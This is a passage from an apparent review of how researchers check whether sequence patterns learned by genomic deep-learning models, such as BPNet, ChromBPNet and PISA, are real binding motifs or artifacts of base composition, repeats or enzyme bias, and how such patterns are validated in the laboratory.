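A learned pattern can also be a known DNA element that a catalogue of transcription factors isn't meant to cover. One of the main patterns BPNet learned was the B-box, which helps cells copy the genes for transfer RNAs, the molecules that carry amino acids during protein production. A researcher who searched only for transcription factor motifs might have missed it.

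### Base composition

The promoters of many genes are rich in G and C, so a network can raise its accuracy by detecting G and C content, as the SP1 networks probably did. The resulting patterns are often stretches with many CG pairs and no clear shape. The usual precaution is to train on bound or accessible regions together with background regions of the same G and C content. The HDMA team did this, but still had to remove CG-dominated patterns by hand. As with SP1, regions matched for overall G and C content still differ in finer ways that the network can use.

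A more direct check is to insert the pattern into random sequences, then insert shuffled versions of it. If the shuffled versions raise the prediction just as much, the network is responding to base composition. This is safer than discarding every CG-rich pattern, which would remove some real motifs. Liu and colleagues found that the motifs that dominate promoters in all tissues, including those of NRF1 and BANP, are generally CG-rich.

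### Repeated DNA

A retrotransposon is a stretch of DNA that spreads through a genome by way of an RNA copy, which an enzyme turns back into DNA and inserts elsewhere. Some have left thousands of near-identical copies. If the original contained binding sites for two proteins 30 bases apart, the copies inherit both sites and the distance between them. A program that looks for recurring patterns will report this spacing as if it mattered for the proteins' function.

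Avsec and colleagues found that this was the main source of strict motif spacings in mouse stem cells. They mapped the proteins Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 with ChIP-nexus, a refinement of ChIP-seq that locates binding to within about a base. TF-MoDISco extracted 51 patterns from 147,974 bound regions. Eighteen of these had frequency matrices more than 40 bases long, with between 30 and 100 bits of information. A position carries 2 bits when every copy has the same base there.

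A pattern with 30 bits should occur by chance about once in 2³⁰, or a billion, positions. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion base pairs, so a pattern this specific that recurs many times has almost certainly spread by copying. More than 80% of the 18 long patterns overlapped annotated repeats, most commonly the remains of ancient retroviruses. Of the most common 1% of distances between pairs of motifs, 83% mapped to these viral remains, and many were longer than 20 bases, more than proteins that bind side by side usually need.

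Comparing the pattern with a map of known repeats therefore catches most such cases. Comparing the pattern's two matrices can also show which parts of the repeat matter to the prediction. In one of the 18 patterns, the frequency matrix showed a long, nearly fixed sequence from a repeat family called RLTR9E, while the contribution weight matrix highlighted only the short pieces that affected the predicted binding.

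The team used only reads that map to a single place in the genome, and these showed that the proteins did bind inside the retrotransposons. But copying a retrotransposon also copies the spacing between its motifs, so a common spacing need not reflect a biological rule. The team therefore removed these retrotransposons before testing which spacings are unusually common in the genome. The looser preferences that remained, such as Nanog's, are better evidence of motif syntax.

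### The enzyme in ATAC-seq

ATAC-seq data reflect both how exposed the DNA is and where the enzyme Tn5 prefers to insert. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, examined how a network handles this mixture. They first trained an ordinary network on ATAC-seq data from K562 cells to predict the total number of insertions in each 1,000-base region and their distribution along it. They then calculated attribution scores for each prediction separately.

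The scores for the total number of insertions gave familiar motifs, including those of CTCF, SP1, and GATA1 with its partner TAL1. The scores for the distribution of insertions gave several patterns that matched no transcription factor, and the most prominent of them strongly resembled Tn5's own sequence preference. They also gave some real motifs, but these were less common and looked distorted. The enzyme's preference apparently changes where insertions fall within an open region but hardly affects how many there are, so an unmatched pattern that appears only in the scores for the distribution probably reflects assay bias.

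ChromBPNet removes the bias by learning it separately:

1. Train a small network on background regions, where few proteins bind. The pattern of insertions there depends mostly on the enzyme.
2. Extract the patterns this bias network has learned, and check that none is a transcription factor motif. If one is, choose background regions with less signal and train again.
3. Freeze the bias network's weights and scale its predictions to fit the whole training set, including the accessible regions.
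4. Train a larger network to predict what the bias network leaves unexplained.
5. Disconnect the bias network and use only the larger one for predictions and attribution scores.

After this procedure, the Tn5 patterns disappeared from the scores for the distribution, and the motifs of known transcription factors became clear. GATA1 motifs in GM12878, a line of immune cells, served as a negative control. These cells don't produce GATA proteins, so nothing should shield the motifs from Tn5. Before the correction, the network predicted a footprint at these motifs (the dip in insertions that a bound protein leaves), identical to the one that the bias network predicted by itself. The footprint disappeared after the correction.

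Pampari and colleagues also compared ATAC-seq with DNase-seq, which measures accessibility with a different enzyme. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. In K562 cells, the distance between the two methods' measured signals averaged 0.81, partly because the data are sparse. The distance was 0.58 between uncorrected predictions and 0.26 between corrected ones, so much of the disagreement came from sparse data and the enzymes. Comparing the two methods also helps check a single pattern, since a preference of Tn5, the ATAC-seq enzyme, should not appear in DNase-seq.

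The correction can introduce its own errors. When the team trained the bias network on naked DNA, stripped of its proteins, the network learned a slightly different preference from the one Tn5 shows on DNA packed in chromatin. The main network then produced motifs contaminated with extra G and C. Searching a database with those motifs could have produced mismatches caused entirely by the poor correction.

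### PISA and the enzyme in MNase-seq

Enzyme bias is harder to remove from MNase-seq, which maps nucleosomes, the spools of histone proteins that DNA winds around. The enzyme MNase digests exposed DNA, and sequencing the protected fragments shows where nucleosomes sat. But MNase also cuts some sequences more readily than others. ChromBPNet's method relies on background regions with little biological signal, but nucleosomes cover most of the yeast genome, so MNase-seq has no such background there.

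A method called PISA, short for pairwise influence by sequence attribution, helped to solve this. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization with Deep Learning Models*, published it in Nature Communications in August 2026. Ordinary attribution gives each input base one score for its effect on the whole output window. PISA gives each base a separate score for its effect on every output position. If P(i, j) is the contribution of input base i to the prediction at output position j, the scores satisfy

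Σᵢ P(i, j) = vⱼ(S) − v̄ⱼ(R)

Here vⱼ(S) is the network's output at position j for the real sequence S, on a natural log scale, and v̄ⱼ(R) is its average output there for a set of reference sequences R. Suppose a base in a motif raises the output 15 positions away by 0.7, roughly doubling the signal, and lowers the output at the motif by 0.7, roughly halving it. A single score for the window could be close to zero, but PISA shows both effects and where they occur.

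The scores are Shapley values, which DeepSHAP approximates, and these are additive. As BPReveal's *PISA*, the documentation of the team's software, explains, this matters for networks corrected in ChromBPNet's way. Such a network adds the outputs of the bias network and the main network, so the scores add up too:

P(combined) = P(bias) + P(main)

A researcher can therefore examine the main network alone and be confident that its scores are meaningful.

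PISA revealed MNase's preference because it shows how far each base's influence reaches. A motif that positions a nucleosome affects the signal over a wide area, whereas the enzyme's preference mainly affects the position where it cuts. In the uncorrected network, the bias appeared as a spike of influence from the bases at the cut site.

To separate the effects of motifs on nucleosomes from MNase's sequence bias, the team compared the two ends of each protected fragment. If a motif moves a nucleosome, both ends should move together. If MNase favours a sequence, only the end at that sequence is affected. The team calculated PISA scores separately for the two kinds of end and shifted one set by 179 bases, close to the average fragment length, so that the effects of nucleosomes lined up. They cancelled what the two sets shared and used the remainder as an artificial record of the bias, on which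 they trained a bias network. TF-MoDISco extracted 40 patterns from it, and none resembled a biological motif. The most frequent showed AT-rich sequence next to CG-rich sequence, as expected from MNase's known preference.

McAnany and colleagues measured the height of the spike at the cut site with and without correction. It was 0.87 without correction, 0.23 with a bias network trained on naked DNA, 0.07 with the existing statistical tool SeqOutBias, and 0.03 with the PISA-based correction.

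The corrected network had learned four sequence features linked to nucleosome positions. Three were the motifs of Abf1, Reb1 and Rsc3, yeast proteins that bind DNA and influence the position of nearby nucleosomes. The fourth was polyA, a run of As. When the team inserted each feature into 50 random places in the genome, the predicted nucleosome positions changed by much more than the background variation. Abf1 and Reb1 had the strongest effects. An artificial sequence designed to hold nucleosomes in the test tube had about the same effect as a single polyA or Rsc3 motif, despite being more than ten times as long.

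PolyA is a good test of the classification because it has no standard entry in JASPAR and no known yeast transcription factor binds it. It is also AT-rich, so an obvious alternative explanation is that the pattern is left over from MNase's sequence preference. But its predicted effect is broad, which is evidence against that explanation, since the enzyme's preference should act locally. The team also identified barriers, places where nucleosomes resist being shifted. Over half of these had no Abf1, Reb1 or Rsc3 motif nearby, and many contained several polyA runs. Half of the domain boundaries found by Micro-C, a separate technique, lay within 87 bases of a barrier. But Micro-C also cuts DNA with MNase, so this agreement is weaker support than agreement with a method that uses a different enzyme.

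Correcting for enzyme bias can also leave a pattern's identity ambiguous. In ATAC-seq data from fruit flies, McAnany and colleagues found a pattern of repeated CA pairs that contributes to Tn5's bias. Insertions rise sharply at CA repeats across the genome, but they dip slightly at the repeats that the network identified as important, as they might if a protein were bound there. The same sequence may reflect the enzyme in some places and biology in others, so researchers cannot always assign a pattern to one category.

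### The reviewers' objections to PISA

In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer objected that PISA is just DeepSHAP applied to one output position at a time, without the summing that usually follows. The team agreed that the algorithm is "computationally trivial" and stopped calling it a new interpretation tool. This affects how much credit PISA deserves more than how useful it is for telling patterns apart.

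The same reviewer called the barrier analysis circular. Biologists already knew that Abf1 and Reb1 hold nucleosomes in place, so a network that predicts MNase-seq well must have learned their motifs, and finding them at barriers is no surprise. The reviewer is right, so the two motifs serve as positive controls. The team replied that most barriers lie away from known motifs and rewrote the section to emphasise polyA. The argument for novelty depends more on polyA than on the two motifs, but polyA is also the feature most open to doubts about the enzyme.

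A third objection was that the bias correction assumes nucleosomes affect the two ends of a fragment symmetrically. Where a nucleosome is partly unwrapped, the effects would not fully cancel, and real biological signal could end up in the bias record, where the main network would never learn it. The team retrained the bias network on only the 1,548 of 10,320 regions with the most uniform fragments and got nearly the same result. They also found that changing the 179-base shift by 5 bases or more let some signal from gene starts into the bias network. They still call the assumption a definite limitation, and the correction could have removed weak asymmetric signals without anyone noticing.

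Reviewers also noted that few of the findings had been tested in the laboratory. In the first version, the team had edited a single yeast promoter, PHO5, to shift a nucleosome as the network predicted. The team then added two more designs, only one of which behaved as predicted. They also extended the analysis of motif effects from a few striking sites to 400 Oct4-Sox2 and 400 Nanog motifs, and the reviewers were satisfied.

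When the team replaced DeepSHAP with in silico mutagenesis, the motifs remained, but the bases in the body of the nucleosome received almost no attribution. DNA that wraps easily around a nucleosome does so because of many weak preferences spread along its length, so changing any one base makes little difference. A real signal of this kind may never form a pattern that can be compared with a database, so any catalogue of patterns may miss it.

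### How one catalogue sorted its patterns

The HDMA project shows which patterns remain after many of these checks. The networks for the 189 remaining cell types yielded 6,362 patterns, which the team merged automatically into 834. They used Tomtom to compare each one with 5,193 known motif matrices, at a very loose threshold (an E-value of 10). They then inspected the closest matches by eye and assigned labels, usually naming a protein family. Finally, they merged near-duplicates and removed 107 patterns that were noisy, low in complexity or dominated by CG pairs. An analysis notebook by the Greenleaf Lab gives the counts before and after this last step.

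| Category | After automatic merging | Final catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Known motif | 147 | 86 |
| Known motif with extra influential bases beside it | 128 | 51 |
| Composite of two similar motifs | 135 | 107 |
| Composite of two different motifs | 263 | 222 |
| Unresolved (resembles no known motif) | 43 | 38 |
| Labelled "repeat" | 7 | 2 |
| Labelled "partial" | 4 | 2 |
| Excluded | 107 | 0 |
| Total | 834 | 508 |

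The match rate depends heavily on whether one counts composites. Only 137 of the 508 patterns (27%) match a single known motif, but including composites of known motifs raises the figure to 92%. The number of unresolved patterns also depends on which patterns the team excluded. It removed 107 after inspecting them by eye, nearly three times as many as it left unresolved. Most of the removed patterns were probably worthless, but a stricter or more lenient inspector could easily have ended up with a different number of apparent discoveries.

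The 38 unresolved patterns make up 7% of the catalogue. Four of the 15 patterns that reduce accessibility are unresolved, so repressive sequences may be less well catalogued, though the numbers are small. One of the four is labelled "unresolved, repressive, YY1/2-like", which sensibly records a partial resemblance without assigning the pattern to a protein.

Some explanations for these 38 patterns are already unlikely, because the team used ChromBPNet's correction for Tn5, averaged the attribution scores over five training runs and removed the obvious composition effects. Two of the patterns are palindromes, sequences that read the same on both strands, and the networks use them mainly in stomach, lung and liver. Many transcription factors bind palindromes as pairs of identical proteins, which makes these two promising candidates for real binding sites. But Tn5 also works as a pair, so the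 shape alone doesn't rule out an artifact of the enzyme. Their restriction to three organs is better evidence against one, because the enzyme was the same everywhere. It isn't conclusive, since the team processed each organ as a separate batch, but it would be odd for three batches to share a fault that the other nine lacked.

The unresolved patterns therefore remain candidates until evidence from outside the network, usually a laboratory experiment, shows that they do something in cells.

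| Identity of the unmatched pattern | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment of a known motif | The upstream part of the CTCF site | See whether it occurs at a fixed distance from the rest of the motif |
| Filter or pattern that learned nothing | Low-complexity patterns in ten HDMA cell types | Retrain the network, and switch the filter off to see whether predictions change |
| Two motifs fused at a fixed spacing | The E-box with the ALX4 motif | Search with each half, then vary the spacing in artificial sequences |
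| Real motif missing from the database | Nanog | Search newer catalogues, test-tube measurements and crystal structures |
| Base composition | CG-dominated patterns in the HDMA | Compare the effect of the pattern with that of shuffled versions |
| Repeated DNA | The RLTR9E repeat in mouse stem cells | Compare with a map of repeats, and the frequency matrix with the contribution weight matrix |
| Assay bias | The sequence preference of Tn5 | Look for it in a bias network, and in data from a different enzyme |
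| New pattern | None confirmed among the 38 unresolved HDMA patterns | Exclude the other identities, then seek evidence from outside the network |

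## What evidence shows that an unmatched pattern is a discovery?

A pattern is a discovery only if it is real biology and nobody has described it before, and an unsuccessful database search establishes neither. *DeepVRegulome* could pair 190 proteins with a JASPAR entry. For 35 of them, the learned motif did not match the known motif of that protein or a close relative, and the paper calls these potential discoveries of new binding preferences. Some may be, but a network trained on one protein's binding data also learns the motifs of partner proteins and the biases of the experiment, which would produce the same mismatch.

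The table lists the main kinds of evidence that a pattern is real, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still explain the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| It reappears in networks trained from other random starts or on other parts of the data | An accident of one training run | Assay bias, base composition, repeated DNA |
| It disappears when the researcher shuffles the sequences | Base composition, or a pattern that the extraction method produces from any input | Assay bias, repeated DNA |
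| Removing or inserting it changes the network's prediction | A pattern that the network doesn't use | Any fault in the training data |
| It predicts the results of a different kind of experiment | The bias of one assay | A sequence that merely accompanies the real cause |
| A protein binds it in a test tube | A sequence that no protein recognises | Binding that has no effect in cells |
| Changing it in the genome of living cells changes binding or gene activity | A sequence that merely accompanies the real cause | Damage to an overlapping site, or an accidental new site |

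### Retraining and shuffling

Retraining a network is easy, but finding the same pattern in several retrained networks is weaker evidence when their training data overlap. If five networks each leave out a different fifth of the data, any two of them share three quarters of their training sequences. Recurrence is stronger evidence when the networks are trained on separate data. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) from different organs learned consistent patterns.

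In the shuffling control, a researcher scrambles each input sequence and repeats the extraction. Any pattern that still appears came from the method or from base composition. A plain shuffle preserves only the number of each base, while a stricter one also preserves how often each pair of adjacent bases occurs. This matters in promoters because they are unusually rich in CG pairs.

### Removing and inserting the pattern

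Removing a pattern tests whether the network's prediction depends on it. Hiding the bases can itself act as a signal, so Liu and colleagues replaced each base of a motif with whichever base had the attribution score closest to zero. They did this at 1,000 sites per motif. Predicted accessibility fell when they removed motifs that the network associated with higher accessibility, and rose slightly when they removed motifs that it associated with lower accessibility.

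Insertion tests whether the pattern is enough by itself. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, turned this into a standard calculation. Take N background sequences x₁ to x_N, and write xₙ + φ for the nth sequence with the pattern φ written over its bases at a chosen position. The global importance of the pattern is

I(φ) = (1/N) Σₙ f(xₙ + φ) − (1/N) Σₙ f(xₙ)

This is the average prediction with the pattern minus the average prediction without it. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else a particular background happens to contain. Here is an invented example in which the network predicts the probability of binding:

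| Background | Without the pattern | With the pattern | With a shuffled copy of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The pattern's global importance is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The shuffled copy has an importance of only 0.05, so most of the effect depends on the order of the bases.

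Hammelman and Gifford average the ratio of the two predictions instead of the difference. In the example, the ratios are 6, 2.3, 9 and 1.7, which average 4.75. Nearly half of the total comes from background 3, where the starting prediction was close to zero. They report that the ratio is more robust when bound sequences are rare in the data, and add a rank test of whether the effect is consistent across backgrounds. The example's four backgrounds would be far too few for that test; Koo and colleagues used 1,000.

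Koo and colleagues tried their method on networks that predict how strongly proteins bind short RNAs in RNAcompete, a test-tube experiment. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible six-base sequence in turn. The protein's known motif, UGCAUG (RNA has U in place of T), had the highest importance. They then changed its bases one at a time, and the changes in importance correlated with separate measurements of binding strength (p = 0.0015). The procedure needs no motif database, so researchers can also use it on proteins with no known motif.

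For nearly all of the 244 experiments, the same networks also predicted stronger binding when there were Gs and Cs near one end of the RNA, and inserting GCGCGC at that end reproduced the effect. A preference shared by so many unrelated proteins more likely comes from the experiment than from the proteins. Koo and colleagues do not know what causes it, but note that many steps of the protocol could.

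The main weakness of insertion is that it depends on the network's predictions for artificial sequences, which may resemble nothing in its training data. The SP1 network that scored random sequence at 0.95 is an extreme case. Koo and colleagues warn about this problem, and their results held when they repeated the analysis with seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real sequences with low, middling and high measured binding. But RNAcompete uses deliberately diverse sequences, so random RNA looks much like the training data. Networks trained on the genome don't have this advantage. For networks trained on ChIP-seq, Koo and colleagues suggest using the unbound control sequences as backgrounds.

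Inserting a pattern can also create an unintended site where the pattern meets the background sequence. This may have happened with the 18 motif pairs that Liu and colleagues left unclassified.

Low global importance doesn't prove that a pattern is irrelevant either. The protein VTS1 binds its motif preferentially in the loop of an RNA hairpin, and Koo and colleagues' network predicted stronger binding for the motif there than in the hairpin's stem or in random RNA. Averaging over random backgrounds would therefore understate the motif's effect.

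### SEAM

SEAM avoids artificial backgrounds by staying close to one real sequence. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, a preprint from October 2025, describe four steps:

1. Make 100,000 copies of a genomic sequence, randomly changing about 10% of the bases in each.
2. Calculate an attribution map for every copy, meaning the scores of all its bases.
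3. Cluster the maps, so that copies in which the network relies on the same features fall together.
4. Average the maps in each cluster, and measure how much each position varies among the cluster's sequences.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the variation at each position, where p is the frequency of each of the four bases. At a position that doesn't affect the clustering, 90% of the copies keep the original base and about 3.3% have each of the others, so H is about 0.63 bits. If a cluster's mechanism depends on a base, all its copies keep it and H is near 0. If a cluster consists of copies in which mutations have destroyed a binding site, mutated bases are over-represented at that site and H rises above 0.63.

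A researcher can use this to examine an unmatched pattern. If its positions are all near 0 in some clusters and mostly above 0.63 in others, the network is treating them as a unit, as it would a binding site. A ten-base site stays intact in about 35% of the copies (0.9¹⁰), so the library contains many copies with the site intact and many with it mutated.

SEAM also shows that one or two mutations can change or move a binding site. In one fruit fly enhancer, a single mutation turned an activating AP-1 site into a site for the repressor TTK, and the predicted activity fell sharply. Two mutations together moved an AP-1 site three bases to the right with little effect on predicted activity.

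Some of the attribution signal barely changed from cluster to cluster. In the promoter of the human gene PPIF, this diffuse background followed the G and C content. Subtracting it left sites that closely matched three JASPAR motifs. The same subtraction could help distinguish a compact unmatched site from an effect of base composition.

Seitz and colleagues argue that the background reflects biology, because it was nearly the same across attribution methods and across networks trained on ATAC-seq and on DNase-seq. This agreement is evidence against an enzyme's preference as the cause, but it is weaker evidence against other faults, because the networks shared one design, ChromBPNet, and both assays amplify and sequence DNA in steps that are sensitive to G and C content.

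### Evidence from outside the network

All of these computer tests can succeed on a pattern that the network learned from a fault in its data. The first real protection against that is to test the pattern on data from a different kind of experiment. In *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities*, Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues (2025) compared ten motif-finding programs on data from five kinds of binding experiment, testing each motif on new data from the same kind of experiment and on data from the others. They note that a program may do well within one kind of experiment partly because it captures that experiment's biases. Predicting the results of several kinds is therefore a much harder test.

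Binding in a test tube shows that a protein recognises the sequence without help from the rest of the cell, but it is hard to know which protein to try. If the network was trained on one protein's binding data, that protein is the obvious candidate, whereas any protein in the cell could be responsible for a pattern learned from accessibility data.

Failure in the test tube is only modest evidence against a pattern. The protein may need a partner, a chemical modification or chemically modified DNA, or the experiment may simply fail. The 177 proteins for which Jolma and colleagues accepted a motif came from the Codebook project. One of the project's methods, GHT-SELEX, tests which fragments of real genomic DNA a protein binds. *GHT-SELEX demonstrates unexpectedly high intrinsic sequence specificity and complex DNA binding* reports that the method succeeded for only 139 proteins, so it missed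 about a fifth of the proteins that do have a motif. Only 102 of the 139 also succeeded in both the standard version, which uses random DNA, and ChIP-seq.

Editing the genome of living cells gives the most direct evidence that a sequence matters in its natural location. Avsec and colleagues made such edits to test what BPNet had learned about Nanog, and other researchers have mutated sequences in and around exons to test patterns from splicing networks. Each edit takes considerable work, so studies usually test only a few. McAnany and colleagues, for example, tested three designs in yeast.

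Natural variation allows a version of the same test without new edits, but only at sites where the two copies of a chromosome happen to differ. Human cells carry two copies of most chromosomes, which differ at many single bases. If a protein binds one copy more than the other, the cause may be a difference in its motif. Jolma and colleagues looked at 2,260 cases of unequal binding in which the two versions of a site had clearly different motif scores. The protein bound the copy with the better score more strongly in 1,682 of them, or 74%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

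### What it cost to add 177 motifs

The Codebook project shows how much work it can take to turn candidates into accepted motifs. Over nearly six years, the team ran 4,377 experiments on the uncharacterised proteins, about 25 for each accepted motif, and only 1,073 of the experiments succeeded. The team also tested 61 proteins that earlier studies had characterised and obtained motifs for 58, so its methods seldom miss a protein entirely when used together.

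Vorontsov and colleagues, members of the GRECO-BIT group that did much of the Codebook analysis, generated 219,939 candidate matrices from the data and then removed many that looked like artefacts. Some artefacts were real motifs of the wrong protein, because experiments using human cell extracts also picked up the motifs of abundant proteins such as YY1. A test-tube result can therefore look like a new motif for one protein when it is a known motif of another.

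Their rule for approving an experiment partly relied on known biology. A motif could qualify either by agreeing across different kinds of experiment or by resembling a related protein's motif and scoring well in the tests. The second route is sensible for a large protein family, but it makes familiar-looking motifs somewhat easier to accept than unfamiliar ones.

The number of new motifs also depends on the counting method. Jolma and colleagues clustered their motifs with catalogued motifs for 1,211 human transcription factors and found 613 clusters, of which 92 contained only Codebook motifs. A different database, similarity measure and clustering procedure gave 653 clusters, of which 135 contained only Codebook motifs. The team describes the outcome as robust to the choice of method, and both counts do show a substantial addition, but the second is nearly 50% larger than the first. The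 project's headline figure of around 130 is close to the higher count.

### A test against time

Codebook also allows a test that needs no new experiments. A researcher takes a motif database as it stood on some date, lists the network patterns that match nothing in it, and checks how many of them match motifs that other laboratories established later. Such a match would be strong evidence of a discovery, because nobody could have chosen the pattern to agree with a motif that was not yet in the database.

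As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test using the Codebook and GRECO-BIT motifs, although the materials exist. On 4 August 2025, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2025) released *HDMA TF-MoDISco motifs per cluster*, which contains the patterns for the 189 cell types in the Human Development Multiomic Atlas for which they had trained high-quality networks. The 38 patterns that the atlas team left unresolved are natural candidates for the test. The networks learned from accessibility data, not from the Codebook binding experiments. The tester would still need to confirm that none of the 5,193 matrices in the atlas team's original search came from Codebook.

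The test would have to produce more matches than expected by chance. With a threshold of E ≤ 0.05, 38 meaningless patterns would produce about two matches, and five or more about 4% of the time. Scrambled versions of the 38 patterns would give a better estimate of the chance rate. The tester should also include the patterns that the atlas team discarded, some of which it rejected because CG pairs dominated them. Jolma and colleagues found that many of the newly characterised proteins bind CG-rich motifs, so a few of the discarded patterns might be real. A match to one of the simplest such motifs, little more than a single CG, would be almost no evidence that a pattern is real.

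A low number of matches would be hard to interpret. About half of the Codebook proteins examined in cells bind mostly outside promoters and enhancers, so a network trained on accessible DNA would have little chance to learn their motifs. Others may be absent from the fetal tissues in the atlas.

The closest existing results are the 41 motifs that Ovek Baydar and colleagues promoted from JASPAR's unvalidated collection for the 2026 release, roughly one in twenty of the motifs in that collection. This fraction doesn't show how often patterns found by networks turn out to be real, because most of the other motifs may not have been tested, and the collection came largely from experiments rather than networks.

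In the related IBIS challenge, teams used data from several kinds of experiment to model poorly studied human transcription factors, and the organisers scored the models' predictions on held-back data. Gryzunov, Penzar and colleagues report in *Inferring binding specificities of human transcription factors with the wisdom of crowds* that well-designed deep networks consistently beat position weight matrices, but only slightly. Networks can evidently learn the binding preferences of proteins that databases barely cover. The challenge did not test whether the patterns researchers extract from such networks are right.

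Testing unmatched patterns against later discoveries also requires researchers to keep those patterns, and some don't. *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures*, a study of human immune cells, kept patterns that closely resembled a known motif without reaching statistical significance and named them after the protein with the nearest motif. It excluded patterns that it could not assign to any protein, although both groups had failed the same test, so only the familiar-looking patterns remained available for later work.

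### Has somebody already described it?

A real pattern may already be known, and searching one database is a poor way to find out. Of the 168 transcription factors in *DeepVRegulome* with no JASPAR entry of their own, 153 had networks whose motif was significantly similar to another protein's. Those networks may have learned something new about a protein, but the motif itself was hardly new.

A careful search compares the pattern, and each half of it if it is long, with motifs in several current databases, including unvalidated motifs and those from other species. It also covers the literature, where older papers often give a binding site as a short string of letters or under the name of a DNA element. Curators miss some papers, and JASPAR invites readers on its website to point out any that could support its unvalidated motifs.

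The search also needs repeating just before publication. During the Codebook project, other groups published binding data and motifs for 20 of its proteins. When Jolma and colleagues surveyed other databases, they found that plausible motifs for 33 further human transcription factors had appeared since the 2018 census. Naming the databases, their versions and the date of the search lets a reader check the claim later.

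It helps to say exactly what is new. The new finding may be a sequence that nobody has linked to binding, a known motif that nobody has linked to a particular protein, or a known motif with an unreported effect. For three pairs of motif families, Liu and colleagues noted that earlier work had reported joint effects but had hardly studied spacing and orientation, so they suggested only that the spacing rules may be new.

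### Which patterns to test in the laboratory

Researchers usually choose their highest-scoring patterns for laboratory tests, so the success rate gives little information about the rest. Suppose a method finds 200 unmatched patterns, and 80% of the 20 top-scoring ones are real, 30% of the next 80 and 5% of the last 100. Then 16 + 24 + 5 = 45 of the 200 patterns are real, or 22.5%. A team that tests ten of the top 20 will confirm about eight. If it reports only that result, readers may assume that most of the 200 are real.

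Liu and colleagues' experiments on enhancers show the same effect of selection, although they started from measured accessibility rather than a network's patterns. Several mouse enhancers that a database listed as active in the heart were accessible only in liver cells. Experts reviewed the top candidates and picked six as active in the liver, and tissue sections confirmed all six. This is good evidence that the database was incomplete for those six enhancers, but it can't show how often accessibility data would be right when they disagree with the database.

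Zhou and colleagues address the problem in a set of seven guidelines, which they compare to the rules for clinical trials. The guidelines form three tiers by effort:

- **Low effort, which they consider mandatory:** use at least three explanation methods of different kinds, compare them with random scores and shuffled sequences, set numerical criteria in advance and report results for all test sequences.
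- **Moderate effort:** hide or keep only the top-ranked bases and compare the effect with that of random bases, then repeat the tests in different settings, such as GC-rich and AT-rich DNA.
- **High effort:** run laboratory experiments on targets drawn at random from across the whole range of scores, register the targets beforehand, include positive and negative controls, and report every failure and inconclusive result.

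Testing a random sample from each score group would correct the estimate in the example above. A team that tested ten patterns from each group would expect about eight, three and perhaps one to succeed. Multiplying each group's success rate by its size and adding the results gives a rough estimate of the true total. Testing low-scoring patterns also reveals what the method misses, which testing only the top candidates cannot do. Registering the targets in advance stops a team from quietly replacing one after a disappointing first result.

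The first tier requires little more than computing time, but one of its rules is hard to apply. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree. In their own audit, every pair of methods disagreed considerably on average, yet all five located CTCF sites reasonably well. Without a stated limit on disagreement, the rule could stop nearly every study, including sound ones.

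Laboratory work is the main expense, and Zhou and colleagues concede that most studies can afford only a few tests. This weakens the case for random sampling in small studies. Three successes in five random tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. A laboratory that wants to find a new binding site would also have spent most of its budget on unlikely candidates. A reasonable compromise is to choose some targets by score and others at random, and to report the two success rates separately.

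Nagai and colleagues describe massively parallel reporter assays, which measure the activity of a large collection of DNA sequences under the same conditions. These assays make it much easier to test randomly chosen patterns, since a team could include hundreds of them, each with a mutated copy for comparison. Many such assays test the sequences on small separate pieces of DNA, so a pattern that works only in its natural place in the genome could show no effect.

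## What have networks revealed about the sequence around known binding sites?

The position weight matrices in a motif database do not describe the sequence around a binding site. Biologists knew that this sequence matters, mostly from experiments that changed one enhancer at a time, but searches across whole genomes had rarely found general rules. A network that takes long stretches of DNA as input can learn such rules, and researchers can extract them by altering the sequence around a motif and recording how the prediction changes.

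### Nanog and the turn of the helix

Before BPNet, biologists knew that Sox2 and Nanog can bind to each other, and one report had proposed a fixed motif that combined their sites. But nobody had described how the distance between separate Sox2 and Nanog sites affects binding.

Avsec and colleagues trained BPNet on sequences of 1,000 bases. For each protein and each DNA strand, the network predicts the total binding signal and how it is spread across the bases. On chromosomes held out of training, the predicted positions of strong signal matched the measurements about as well as repeat experiments matched each other. The predicted totals were less accurate (a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.94 between repeat experiments), perhaps because total binding also depends on the state of the chromatin and on DNA outside the 1,000 bases.

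The team then used the trained network for spacing experiments on artificial DNA. In essence this is global importance analysis with a second motif and a variable distance:

1. Insert motif A, say Nanog's, into many random sequences, and record the average height of the predicted Nanog footprint, h(A).
2. Insert motif B, say Sox2's, at a distance of d bases from motif A in new random sequences, and record the height at the same place, h(AB).
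3. Correct h(AB) for any signal that motif B itself adds at that place.
4. Calculate h(AB) / h(A), and repeat for every distance d.

Suppose the Nanog footprint has a height of 10 alone and 16 with a Sox2 motif 20 bases away, and the Sox2 motif itself accounts for 2 of the 16. The ratio is 14/10, so the Sox2 motif raises predicted Nanog binding by 40%. To measure the effect in the other direction, the team kept the Sox2 motif in place and moved the Nanog motif.

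The network predicted that a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind, most strongly within 35 bases, but that a Nanog motif does not help Sox2. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif had the longest reach, raising the predicted binding of Sox2, Nanog and, to a lesser extent, Klf4 from as far as 150 bases away, roughly the length of DNA that wraps around one nucleosome. The other proteins' motifs had little effect on predicted Oct4 binding. Avsec and colleagues suggest that Oct4 and Sox2 bind first and make the DNA accessible to the others.

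The team checked these results by taking real pairs of motifs from the genome and replacing one of each pair with random bases. The directions and distances were much the same, but the effects were smaller, probably because natural motifs are often weaker than the ideal ones in the artificial sequences. The team calls such preferences soft syntax, because the effect depends on the distance between motifs but no single distance is required.

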